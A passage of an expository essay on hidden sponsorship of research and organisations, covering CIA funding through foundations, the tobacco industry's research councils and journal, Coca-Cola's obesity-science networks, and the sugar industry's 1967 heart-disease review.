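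The accounts alone could not prove that the money came from the CIA, because the tax returns showed the sums but not the motives. Patman had connected the Price Fund with the agency but had said nothing about students. Sherburne had told Wood that the Rabb Foundation was one of the agency's channels, but Wood knew this only secondhand. Together, this evidence was enough to prove that the CIA was the source.

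The $15,000 to Farfield shows how many layers the agency used. To discover the deception, Irving Kristol at *Encounter* would have had to ask who funded Farfield, and then who funded that donor. The reporters could trace the money largely because so many donor lists had been misfiled.

On 14 February 1967 the State Department confirmed the students' admission that they had taken CIA money since the early 1950s. Within a week, dozens of reporters following the same links had exposed secret subsidies to dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations.

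### Why the CIA carried on

Senior officials had seen the danger for years. In February 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that some secretly funded projects could just as well be funded openly, and that foundations were sometimes embarrassed to find themselves sharing a project with the agency. That April the White House ordered a study of other ways to fund the projects, but apparently nobody carried it out. In 1962 officials at the tax authority quietly warned that computers and stricter audits would expose the payments sooner or later, and the agency's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, then pressed for changes. The office that arranged cover answered that the CIA's own foundations had had no serious trouble with the tax authority. This was roughly true, but it ignored the tax returns of the genuine foundations, which named the CIA's foundations as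 donors.

The basic difficulty was that the subsidies had grown too large to hide, since the more money a foundation handed on, the more people wondered where it came from. After Patman's disclosure the CIA could not just switch to new foundations, because the public files already linked the recipients to the old ones. The officers who ran the projects, those who arranged the cover and the lawyers each knew only their own part of the problem. Dulles had protected the programme without looking into its details, and his successor, John McCone, seems to have learned how fragile it was only when Patman spoke.

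The agency stopped using the Patman Eight, and the tax authority restricted access to their files and began to screen new returns. But the officers in charge assumed that any further leaks would come slowly. One chief on the covert action staff said the lesson was to keep using foundation cover but "get at it more professionally and extensively". Another officer admitted years later that they could have got out sooner but did not want to, "because we loved what we were doing". According to Warner, the CIA was disengaging from the student association and the Congress for Cultural Freedom in the months before the exposure, so the warnings had some effect, but too late to prevent it.

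In October 1966 an internal CIA study concluded that the public record was far more damaging than anybody had supposed, and that exposure might come within a week or a month. The agency did not warn Congress or the president's intelligence advisers of a disaster on that scale. It investigated Ramparts, compiling reports on the magazine's staff with the FBI's help to find out whether foreigners were behind it. Few if any careers at the agency suffered afterwards, which may help explain why its officers tolerated the risk. Nobody had asked the unwitting recipients, who stood to lose the most from exposure, whether they accepted that risk.

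### What the Katzenbach rule covered

President Johnson appointed a panel of three under Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official at the State Department. It included Helms, whose agency was under examination. Katzenbach later testified that Johnson had set up the panel partly to head off a full investigation by Congress. The panel reported on 24 March 1967, and five days later Johnson accepted its main recommendation, that federal agencies give no "covert financial assistance or support", directly or through others, to American educational or private voluntary organisations.

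The Church Committee found that the CIA had followed the rule, but the rule covered only American organisations. In May 1967 the CIA's head of operations told his staff that they could still deal secretly with American companies and fund international bodies based abroad. The agency gave some domestic organisations large advances before the deadline of 31 December, enough in some cases to last two years. One project in the Far East lost its subsidy, but its trustees promised to continue the same policies without it. The CIA also kept funding about 20 of the projects it had reviewed, including a research and publishing institute based abroad. The rule rested only on the president's acceptance of a report, not on an executive order or a law.

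In *Control of the CIA*, a speech to the House of Representatives, Ryan (1967) proposed stronger measures. The New York congressman introduced one bill to write a ban into the CIA's governing statute and another to make every tax-exempt organisation publish the sources of its income. The second bill addressed the CIA's practice of hiding its funding behind foundations. Reporters had found donors' names by accident, and the tax authority had responded by making sure that such names stayed out of the public files, but Ryan wanted every foundation to publish them.

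Katzenbach's panel also wanted a way to give public money openly to worthy organisations abroad. A second committee, under Rusk, debated this until May 1968 without result, partly because it could not settle which political views deserved public support. CIA officers had decided that question themselves while the subsidies were secret. Congress did not create an open funder, the National Endowment for Democracy, until 1983.

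### Academics after 1967

The biggest gap in the reforms concerned individuals. The CIA assumed from the start that the Katzenbach inquiry was about institutions, and afterwards it told its officers that they could use "any consenting adult". In 1976 the Church Committee found that the agency was secretly using several hundred American academics at more than 100 colleges, universities and institutes. They supplied leads, introduced people to the agency and occasionally wrote books or other propaganda for use abroad. At most of these places, only the academics involved knew of the connection. The agency also used several dozen people for minor tasks without their knowledge.

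The committee distinguished these relationships from the CIA's open contacts with many thousands of academics, whom the agency consulted about their subjects or travels. It had no objection to the open contacts. Most of the secret relationships it described were not covert steering either, in the sense of changing what a field believes. A professor who introduces a foreign student to an intelligence officer betrays a trust but does not change his colleagues' research. Propaganda written under a scholar's name is different, because readers trust it as they would independent scholarship. The CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books before the end of 1967, often without the author's knowledge, and about a quarter were in English. After the scandal, the CIA stopped publishing books in the United States but had some 250 more published abroad. The committee could not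 judge the books' influence because the CIA withheld some of the titles and authors' names.

The CIA had fewer secret relationships with academics in 1976 than in 1966, but no rule prevented the number from rising again. The agency barred its officers from using scholars and students on Fulbright grants, or the staff of the three largest foundations, but it had set these limits itself and could remove them. The committee thought the risk of exposure restrained the agency more than concern for universities did. It still did not recommend a law, because it thought one would be unenforceable and would intrude on academic life. It asked the CIA to make sure that every academic it used, and the head of his or her university, knew of the relationship, and it left universities to set their own standards.

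### Project Camelot

Academics can apply such standards only if they know who is sponsoring the work. In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a large social science study of what causes insurgency in developing countries and how governments might prevent it. An Army-funded research office at American University in Washington ran the project, and its invitation letters to scholars named the Army as sponsor. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Chile, declined an invitation because he objected to the Army's role. In 1965 a consultant to the project approached Chilean academics without being candid about who was paying, but they learned from Galtung's invitation letter that it was the Army. The Chilean press and politicians protested, and the US Defense Secretary cancelled the project that summer, before the main research had begun.

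Camelot was mostly open, so only the approach in Chile resembles covert steering. Camelot collapsed within a year or so of the first invitations, whereas the secret payments to the student association lasted for about 15 years. The two cases differed in many ways, including how a foreign public felt about American soldiers studying its politics. But because Camelot's sponsor had named itself, Galtung could object at the start and had a letter to show his colleagues. The Army's experience also helps to explain why sponsors hide. The two CIA men who visited the New England foundation in 1965 said that the groups they wanted to help could not take their money if people knew it came from the government.

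## The tobacco industry's research council and scientific society

On 4 January 1954 the main American cigarette manufacturers published an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It reached an estimated 43 million people and disputed recent research linking smoking to lung cancer. The companies also announced that they were forming the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for independent research into the question. By 1994 it had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996).

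Unlike the CIA's foundations, which hid where their money came from, the cigarette companies put "tobacco" in the council's name but hid their reasons for paying. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, convinced the company heads that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that they could use it to sow doubt. A 1954 memo from his firm gave the "underlying purpose" of the work as "reassurance of the public", by telling people that weighty scientific opinion saw no proof against cigarettes. Hill & Knowlton then ran the committee for its first few years. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing conflicts of interest*, argues that the campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and academics.

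The committee hired Robert Hockett as its associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943 to fund research supporting its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

### Reviewed grants and lawyers' projects

The council awarded most of its money through a procedure familiar to academics, in which researchers applied and a Scientific Advisory Board of prominent scientists judged the applications. Successful applicants could work as they liked, and the council encouraged them to publish. The council described its programme as research into "tobacco use and health", but few of the grants had any obvious connection with the health effects of smoking. Many paid for basic work on cancer genes, cell receptors and immunology.

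From 1966 the council also paid for "special projects", which did not go through its ordinary review. The tobacco companies and their lawyers chose the projects, and the council distributed the money. The 139 projects funded by 1991 cost about $18 million, a small fraction of the council's spending, but they addressed the questions that mattered in court. In a 1978 memo Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, wrote that the industry's research included special projects meant to find "scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". The council's president, James Glenn, told Congress in 1994 that it had "merely acted as the administrative agent".

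Using lawyers also offered secrecy, because American law keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential under attorney-client privilege. In 1992 a federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, examined some of the 1,500 documents on special projects that a manufacturer wanted to withhold from a smoker who was suing it. He wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation", and concluded that it had thought it could use the privilege to keep damaging results out of court and had abused the privilege to further an allegedly fraudulent scheme.

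Law firms also funded research directly. In the chapter *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero, a pharmacologist who has spent years studying the industry's internal documents, lists projects on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets, all possible explanations for illness that did not involve cigarettes. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on leaked Brown & Williamson documents and concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of external projects. The evidence supports that conclusion well for the lawyers' projects, but the members of the advisory board gave a quite different account.

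They may all have been right, because the board saw only its own part of the programme. Lee Wattenberg, who sat on it in the early 1980s, told the Minnesota Daily, a university newspaper, that the conventional grants were "pretty straight forward" but that he did not know what else the council did. A recipient could know even less. The epidemiologist Theodor Sterling received $5.8 million in special-project money between 1968 and 1990, more than anyone else, and argued in print that official estimates greatly exaggerated tobacco deaths. He told Science that his research had been entirely independent and that until recently he had had "no idea" that lawyers were involved.

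### Second-hand smoke

In the 1970s the industry began to worry about the smoke that non-smokers breathe. If that smoke was harmful, governments would have a reason to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aircraft, and smokers would buy fewer cigarettes. In 1978 a polling company, the Roper Organization, advised the manufacturers' trade association that its best long-term answer was to develop and publicise "credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful". Three years later the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke with lung cancer.

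At an industry meeting in London in February 1988, Philip Morris proposed setting up teams of scientists in the main countries of every region. A national coordinator and American lawyers would organise each team, which would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm, paid many of the consultants. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes how the companies urged consultants there to seek research assignments from government bodies, which would make the group more credible. Consultants from the region attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990.

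The industry also organised conferences. Eleven collections of papers from symposia on passive smoking appeared between 1965 and 1993. Tobacco companies or their affiliates had sponsored six of these, and two of the six did not disclose this. Bero and colleagues compared the symposium papers with a random sample of journal articles on the subject. Forty-six per cent of the symposium papers agreed with the industry that tobacco is not harmful, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles. Twenty-two per cent of the symposium papers named a source of funding, compared with 60 per cent of the journal articles. No independent experts had reviewed the symposium papers before publication, but people who cited them in policy debates often treated them as peer-reviewed articles.

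The tobacco industry hid who was running a study it funded to answer Hirayama's work. One objection to that work was that some people who say they have never smoked are lying or have forgotten. Since smokers often marry smokers, these people's cancers might look like the effect of a spouse's smoke. Tobacco companies paid Japanese investigators to collect data on this problem. Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the companies did not want either to appear in print. An industry consultant published the results as sole author, acknowledging "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". This disclosed the funding but not that lawyers had managed the research.

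E. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, did not know the paper existed until he learned of it from an article Bero had co-written about the internal documents. He still had the original data, and in 2005 he reported that the published analysis had left out results that did not support the industry's objection. With all the data included, the conclusion changed. His report is among the strongest evidence in the tobacco record because he could compare what the sponsor published with what the study had found. Few sponsored studies allow that comparison, and in this case it took ten years.

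In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research institute in Germany and hired a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, as its coordinator. He reported its findings to executives in the United States, who decided which to release. They never published studies showing that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. A commission of the University of Geneva later concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry rather than as an independent researcher.

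### The Center for Indoor Air Research

In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, a non-profit body whose stated mission was to sponsor "quality, objective research" on indoor air. It copied the council's arrangement of scientists choosing some projects and the industry choosing others:

| Programme | Who chose the projects | Money | What they mostly studied |
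|---|---|---|---|
| Council's reviewed grants | Scientific advisers | Most of $243 million, 1954–1994 | Basic biology and cancer research |
| Council's special projects | Companies and their lawyers | About $18 million, 1966–1991 | Questions bearing on the hazards of smoking |
| Center's peer-reviewed projects | Scientific advisers | $11.2 million, 1989–1993 | Indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke (70 per cent) |
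| Center's special-reviewed projects | Tobacco company executives | $4.0 million, 1989–1993 | Second-hand smoke (almost two-thirds) |

Most of the projects the executives chose measured how much smoke people breathed in, and few examined whether it made them ill. Bero suspects that the companies wanted figures to support their claim that exposure was too low to do serious harm. Six of the Center's researchers testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. One Center study concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee investigated the study and found altered and fabricated data.

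The 16 Cities Study, another of the Center's projects, remains in dispute. It concluded that people breathed less second-hand smoke at work than at home, and since 1996 the industry has used this to argue against workplace bans. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, used internal documents to show that the industry had wanted the study for this purpose. Jenkins, the study's lead author, replied in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007), accusing them of selecting evidence to fit a preconceived idea. They had mentioned that a judge refused to let him rely on the study in his testimony, but not that another judge overruled a similar objection within six months. His complaint is fair, but neither the rulings nor the sponsor's motives show whether the measurements were sound.

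### The society and its journal

In the late 1980s the industry also helped set up a learned society, the International Society of the Built Environment. Neither its name nor that of its journal, *Indoor and Built Environment*, suggested a connection to tobacco. Garne, Watson and colleagues searched industry documents for the names of the people who ran both (*Environmental tobacco smoke research published in the journal Indoor and Built Environment*, *The Lancet*, 2005). All six members of the society's executive in 1992 had financial associations with the industry through its lawyers, as did seven of the eight in 2002. In both years, about two-thirds of the journal's editorial board had a history of such associations.

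Garne and colleagues then judged that 40 of the journal's 66 papers on second-hand smoke (61 per cent) reached conclusions favourable to the industry. Of those 40, 36 had at least one author with past industry ties. A journal run by paid consultants could publish consultants' work, and anyone could then cite that work as a paper in a scientific journal. Garne and colleagues concluded only that there was "a serious concern" that the industry might have influenced the content unduly. Their caution is sensible, because sympathetic authors would probably have sent their papers to a sympathetic journal even if its editors had been scrupulous.

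### Who wrote the reassuring reviews

The best statistical evidence covers review articles wherever they were published. Officials and doctors rarely read dozens of studies and rely on reviews instead. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. (Deborah Barnes is not the Barnes who examined the 16 Cities Study.) They assessed each review's quality and recorded its topic, its year, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the conclusion that passive smoking is harmless, holding the others constant.

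Only industry ties made a clear difference to a review's conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. This ratio compares odds, not probabilities, so a BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, was not quite right to report that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to find passive smoking harmless. If one in ten independent reviews had reached that conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 88 gives odds of almost 10 to 1, so about nine in ten affiliated reviews would have reached it, which is still a very large difference.

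The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the bottom of that range is a large effect. The finding that a review's quality made no difference is much weaker, because the interval for quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, and quality might have mattered a good deal without the study detecting it. The study also cannot show that money changed anybody's mind. The industry looked for scientists who already doubted the danger, and paying them would produce the same figures as paying others to change their views. Either way, an official reading one of these reviews needed to know about any industry tie, but three-quarters of the 106 articles did not disclose who had funded them.

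Much of the research on the tobacco papers comes from a few people at the University of California, San Francisco, who were open critics of the industry. The American Cancer Society supported Bero's work, as she acknowledges. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, by a researcher whose findings on second-hand smoke had come under attack, complains that the industry's opponents did not always declare their own interests. They should be held to the same standard as the industry. But the reviews that Barnes and Bero counted are published articles, so a sceptic can repeat the count.

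### What the grantees said, and how the companies used them

The council's defenders had good arguments. The virologist Peter Vogt, a member of its board, called the board "as clean a study section as I've ever served on", comparing it favourably with the panels that award federal grants. Others pointed out that it favoured young scientists when federal money was scarce. Several grantees told Science that they had applied because they respected the board's members. Michael Guerin, a chemist who had received more than $1 million from the council and the Center, asked why the industry shouldn't pay for such research instead of the taxpayer.

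Some grantees published results that the companies can't have liked. In 1979 the epidemiologist Gary Friedman reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, from council-funded work, that smokers had higher rates of heart disease than non-smokers. The council did not stop him but, unusually, it issued a press release stating that the study had made no "suggestion of cause and effect" and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". Friedman thought it an exaggeration to say that the council had trashed his work, but called the release inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

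Even the sound research was useful to the companies, whatever it found and whether or not it concerned smoking. Glenn told Congress about the distinguished institutions the council had supported and named three grantees who later won Nobel Prizes. One of them, Baruj Benacerraf, said there was no evidence that he had personally received any of the money, which had gone to members of his department. In 1990, after a class of ten-year-olds wrote to R. J. Reynolds about the dangers of smoking, the company told their principal that the industry had set up the council in a sincere attempt to find out the truth, and that despite all the research scientists still did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking.

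Tobacco companies were naming the council's grantees and their institutions in their defense against lawsuits. The grantees knew who was paying them, but most had no idea how a lawyer might use their names. Massachusetts General Hospital appointed a committee to investigate. The committee reported in 1994 that the council had not interfered with anyone's research but had "exploited their reputations to enhance the public image" of the industry. The hospital then barred its researchers from taking the council's money.

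The council largely failed to change what scientists believed about active smoking. Kessler's judgment in a later federal case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), treats the Surgeon General's 1964 report as a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease, and the council had been at work for ten years when the report came out. Thirty years later, Glenn was still telling Congress that nobody had shown that smoking in itself caused any disease. His audience was politicians, jurors and smokers, who could not easily tell a real scientific controversy from one that somebody had paid for.

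In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known cause of cancer in humans. According to Bero, some of the tobacco industry's criticisms were valid and improved the EPA's report, but the volume of criticism probably delayed it. The industry later defeated the assessment in court on procedural grounds.

The companies also tried to change how experts judge evidence. Philip Morris lobbied in Europe for official standards of "good epidemiological practice", under which policymakers would disregard any relative risk below 2.0. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent, a relative risk of 1.16. Under the proposed rule, officials would have had to ignore this finding, however well the researchers had measured it. Bero's chapter includes an account by Katherine Smith,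 Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks of a related campaign by British American Tobacco. The company knew that a proposal visibly linked to tobacco was unlikely to succeed, so it worked through a Brussels think tank, the European Policy Centre, and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies. No EU resolution on good epidemiological practice seems to have followed, but the campaign contributed to treaty amendments that obliged the Commission to consider the burden of new rules on business.

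### Leaks, the settlement and the racketeering case

For decades the lawyers kept most of the evidence secret. In the mid-1990s an anonymous source leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a heart specialist and critic of the industry, and the University of California put them in its library. Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth* describes how a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer tried to use them as evidence in early 1995. When the industry claimed the documents were secret, he answered that anybody could read them in a public library.

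The library's archive was small compared with later releases. The 1998 settlement of a lawsuit against the manufacturers by Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, made many more documents available. In November of that year, the attorneys general of 46 states reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the companies, which released millions more documents and closed the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, the trade association. Yet in 2000 Philip Morris started a new external research programme with a structure much like the Center's, including an anonymous internal committee that approved projects. Three of its six scientific advisers had earlier ties to the Center.

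The federal government sued the manufacturers under the racketeering law in September 1999. Before the trial, the court found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had broken an order to preserve documents. It barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The archive is huge but incomplete as a result, and some of its documents have passages blacked out.

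On 17 August 2006 the judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. Her opinion discussed the council, the special projects and the lawyers who ran them at length. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, and to keep the internal documents they had produced in American health cases public for another 15 years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that they also could not recreate the closed research bodies in form or function. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling. In 2009 an appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability and almost all the remedies, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

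Before researchers published the first studies of the tobacco industry's internal documents in 1995, governments had often treated the companies as partners in voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits that research with ending this approach. The international tobacco treaty later included a rule against industry interference in health policy. Few other industries have had to open their files on this scale, and Bero warns that outsiders lack this kind of insight into most other corporate sectors, some of which have borrowed the tobacco companies' methods.

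## Food companies and research on obesity

Much of what researchers know about Coca-Cola's dealings with obesity scientists comes from emails that American state universities, which employed some of the scientists, had to release under open-records laws.

### The Global Energy Balance Network

Many of the emails concern the Global Energy Balance Network, an academic-led non-profit that Coca-Cola helped to set up. Its president was James Hill of the University of Colorado, and its vice-presidents included Steven Blair, an exercise scientist at the University of South Carolina. The New York Times (2015) found that the company had given $1.5 million in 2014 to start the network. Since 2008 Coca-Cola had also provided close to $4 million for projects by Blair and another founder, Gregory Hand.

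"Energy balance" means the balance between the calories people eat and the calories they burn. It depends on both diet and exercise, but the network stressed exercise. In a video announcing the network, Blair complained that the media and scientific press blamed fast food and sugary drinks for obesity. He said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that they were the cause. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the network used studies funded by Coca-Cola to argue that people could eat more without gaining weight if they stayed active. Other health experts answered that exercise has little effect on weight compared with diet. Coca-Cola had an interest in the question because American cities were trying to curb soda drinking and sales were falling.

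On 9 July 2014 Rhona Applebaum, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, emailed a small group of academics a proposal for the network. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) quotes extracts. The proposal described a "growing war between the public health community and private industry", in which the science of energy balance could serve as a weapon. The network would act as an "honest broker", run a campaign "akin to a political campaign", nominate its own scholars for government panels and become the first place journalists called about obesity. Four months earlier Applebaum had told Blair and Hill that the company needed to be "hands-off" once the network got going.

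Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific aims might have been reasonable if they had come from an independent group. They are not neutral. One of them, Gary Ruskin, runs the consumer group that obtained the proposal, and in Environmental Health News' *Coca-Cola’s “war” with the public health community* he calls the affair manipulation masquerading as science. But the quotations come from the company's own plan, and the academics who received it could see what their sponsor wanted.

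In February 2015 Yoni Freedhoff, an obesity doctor at the University of Ottawa, asked who was paying for the network. John Peters, one of its vice-presidents, told his colleagues that they would eventually have to disclose Coca-Cola's funding but would rather find other funders first. He wondered whether listing the universities as funders would "pass the red face test". Earlier that month he had written to a university fundraiser that the network named Coca-Cola as a sponsor but did not want to say how much the company had given. The network also prepared answers for its spokespeople, including one that said the funders neither influenced nor controlled how the money was used. Applebaum reviewed these answers, and Coca-Cola's communications staff vetted them.

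So anyone who pressed could learn that Coca-Cola was a sponsor, but not how much it had paid or that it had planned the campaign. The company did something similar at international congresses on physical activity. In an internal memo of 2012, it said it had no role in choosing the topics its invited experts spoke about. But emails analysed in *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* show that Applebaum helped choose the topics in both 2012 and 2014.

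The New York Times published its report on 10 August 2015. Blair took down the video and retreated from his statement, according to Fortune (2015), while Coca-Cola's chief executive defended the company's belief in healthy diet and exercise. In November reporters published emails showing how much the company had influenced the network, which had said that the money did not affect its work. The network closed within days. Applebaum lost her job, and Coca-Cola began to publish a list of its grants to research and community groups, which had totaled well over $100 million since 2010.

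The network had too little time to change what obesity researchers believed, and there is no good evidence that it did. Its leaders had favoured exercise before it existed, which is presumably why Coca-Cola chose them. The company's influence lasted much longer in China.

### The International Life Sciences Institute in China

In June 2015 the head of the World Health Organization, Margaret Chan, blamed makers of sugary drinks for contributing to obesity. Alex Malaspina, a retired Coca-Cola vice-president, emailed company staff and academics to suggest that a famous scientist visit her, "Maybe Jim Hill". The exchange appears in *Public Meets Private*, a study of the company's contacts with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 1978 Malaspina had founded the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a Washington non-profit, funded mainly by food companies, that brings together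 scientists from industry, government and universities. ILSI has 17 branches, including one in China. In *Making China safe for Coke* (2019), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argued that Coca-Cola had used the Chinese branch to influence the country's policy on obesity.

The share of Chinese adults who were overweight or obese rose from 20.5 per cent in 1991 to 42.3 per cent in 2011, according to The BMJ. The government had little interest in chronic disease and little money for it, but the branch had both the interest and the money. Chen Chunming, a nutritionist, founded the branch in 1993. She had been the first president of the Chinese Academy of Preventive Medicine, the forerunner of the country's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the branch had its office in the CDC's building. By 2015, 38 companies supported it.

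Greenhalgh's evidence, set out most fully in her companion paper *The soda industry and anti-obesity policy*, comes from two main sources. In late 2013 she interviewed 25 people in Beijing, mostly leading obesity specialists. She then went through the branch's newsletters from 1999 to 2015, found 72 items about obesity activities, and sorted them by whether they emphasised exercise, diet, both or neither:

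| Period | Emphasis on exercise | Emphasis on diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | None | 42 per cent |
| 2004–2009 | 37 per cent | |
| 2010–2015 | 60 per cent | 23 per cent |

Greenhalgh also looked at who spoke at the branch's six international conferences on exercise and obesity. Blair spoke at three and Hill at two. Of the 12 foreign speakers, not counting an economist from the American CDC, nine worked for Coca-Cola or had ties to it or to ILSI. All were well-known specialists, but Chinese researchers who came to learn the best Western practice heard mostly from speakers with these ties. At the 2013 conference, which Coca-Cola helped to pay for, Greenhalgh heard Applebaum tell the audience, "It's not our science, it's theirs". This was true, but Applebaum did not add that the company funded scientists who already put exercise first.

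Harvard Gazette (2019) reports that the vast majority of the Chinese experts saw no conflict of interest. ILSI forbade companies to advertise or endorse products through its work, and its leaders thought this rule protected the science. Few, if any, of the experts fully understood how ILSI was financed.

These findings show that the branch's activities moved towards exercise and that people linked to Coca-Cola were prominent in them, but not that Coca-Cola caused the change in Chinese policy. There were only 12 items in the first period, and most dealt with how to measure obesity, so some of the later increase came from a young field turning from definitions to remedies. In 2004 the World Health Organization also told governments that exercise and diet mattered equally, and encouraged companies to help. A government keen on foreign investment might have left soft drinks alone anyway. Greenhalgh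 acknowledges the first two points and says that the industry's effect "cannot be measured with quantitative precision". Some key people were hard to interview, and ministry officials did not respond.

The best evidence of the branch's access to government is its role in the 2003 national guidelines on adult obesity. Chen told Greenhalgh that the branch drafted them, asked the ministry to request the draft, and then revised it with officials. The ministry issued them in its own name without mentioning the branch. The guidelines predate the branch's shift to exercise, and they recommended a diet low in calories and fat. The branch's hidden authorship and its later shift to exercise are both well documented, but nobody has shown that it also secretly drafted the later policies.

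In a reply published in February, ILSI (2019) said that Chinese policy had always combined diet and exercise, that Coca-Cola had not dictated the branch's agenda, and that every project needed at least three corporate funders so that none could dominate. ILSI also said that none of its bodies makes policy recommendations, but it credited the branch with "technical support and recommendations" for the guidelines. Four days later it withdrew two statements after Greenhalgh complained that they misrepresented her. She answered that Coca-Cola had been the only corporate funder of the branch's fellowships in exercise science and the only known corporate funder of Happy 10 Minutes, a school exercise programme.

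ILSI was right that diet never disappeared from Chinese policy, but its examples include oil-control pots and measured salt spoons, which do not affect soft drink consumption. The national healthy-living campaign did not adopt sugar reduction as a theme until 2017, two years after Coca-Cola scaled back its promotion of exercise science. The timing is consistent with Greenhalgh's argument, though it proves little by itself.

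Another critic, R. S. Greene, thought Greenhalgh had been too gentle. Greene worked for the fitness company CrossFit, which was campaigning against the soda industry. In the published responses to *Making China safe for Coke*, Greene pointed out that two of the branch's leaders also held posts in Chinese public health bodies. One of them, Zhao Wenhua, had been a vice-president of the Global Energy Balance Network. Both had published papers declaring no conflict of interest. Greenhalgh replied that such posts did not make them government officials, and that China had no established idea of a conflict of interest. The second point may explain why they didn't declare the connection, but foreign readers of their papers still didn't know about it.

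### The sugar industry and the 1967 review

Greenhalgh could question the people involved in China, but researchers studying older cases often have only a sponsor's papers, and they disagree about what those papers prove. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz used the papers of the Sugar Research Foundation, the trade body whose first scientific director later worked for the tobacco companies' research committee. They found that the foundation commissioned a review of diet and heart disease in 1965 from the Harvard nutritionists Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare. The foundation set the objective, supplied articles and received drafts. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. It singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down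 the evidence against sugar.

Stanton Glantz, who had earlier received the leaked tobacco documents, went further in public. He told Scientific American, for its article *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, that the work had delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades". The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle called the documents a "smoking gun".

Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, argued that the critics had stretched the comparison with tobacco too far and had the sequence of events wrong. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), Hegsted's group had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry, but the sugar industry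 heard about it and paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their theory. At the time, food companies funded scientists on both sides of the question, and journals did not require authors to disclose such funding. The American Heart Association had already advised people to eat less saturated fat.

In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz (2018) replied that the review had applied a double standard, judging studies that implicated sugar more harshly than those that implicated fat. They added that Hegsted's earlier work did not excuse this. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that reviews in the 1960s normally mixed evidence with opinion, and that nobody had shown this one would have come out differently without the sugar industry's money.

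Both sides may be right, because they are answering different questions. Anyone can test the charge of a double standard by applying the same criteria to all the studies the review discusses. If the charge holds, the review was biased, but the bias could have come from Hegsted's own convictions rather than from the foundation. His dairy study shows that he was willing to publish results a sponsor disliked. This is evidence that he didn't sell his opinion, but the sugar industry could still have paid him because his opinion suited it.

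Stare's case is less clear. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a history published in 2025, reports that the foundation had been quietly funding him since 1944. This weakens the argument that the scientists formed their views before the sugar money arrived. But his early grants were for research on tooth decay, so they are weak evidence of how he formed his views on heart disease.

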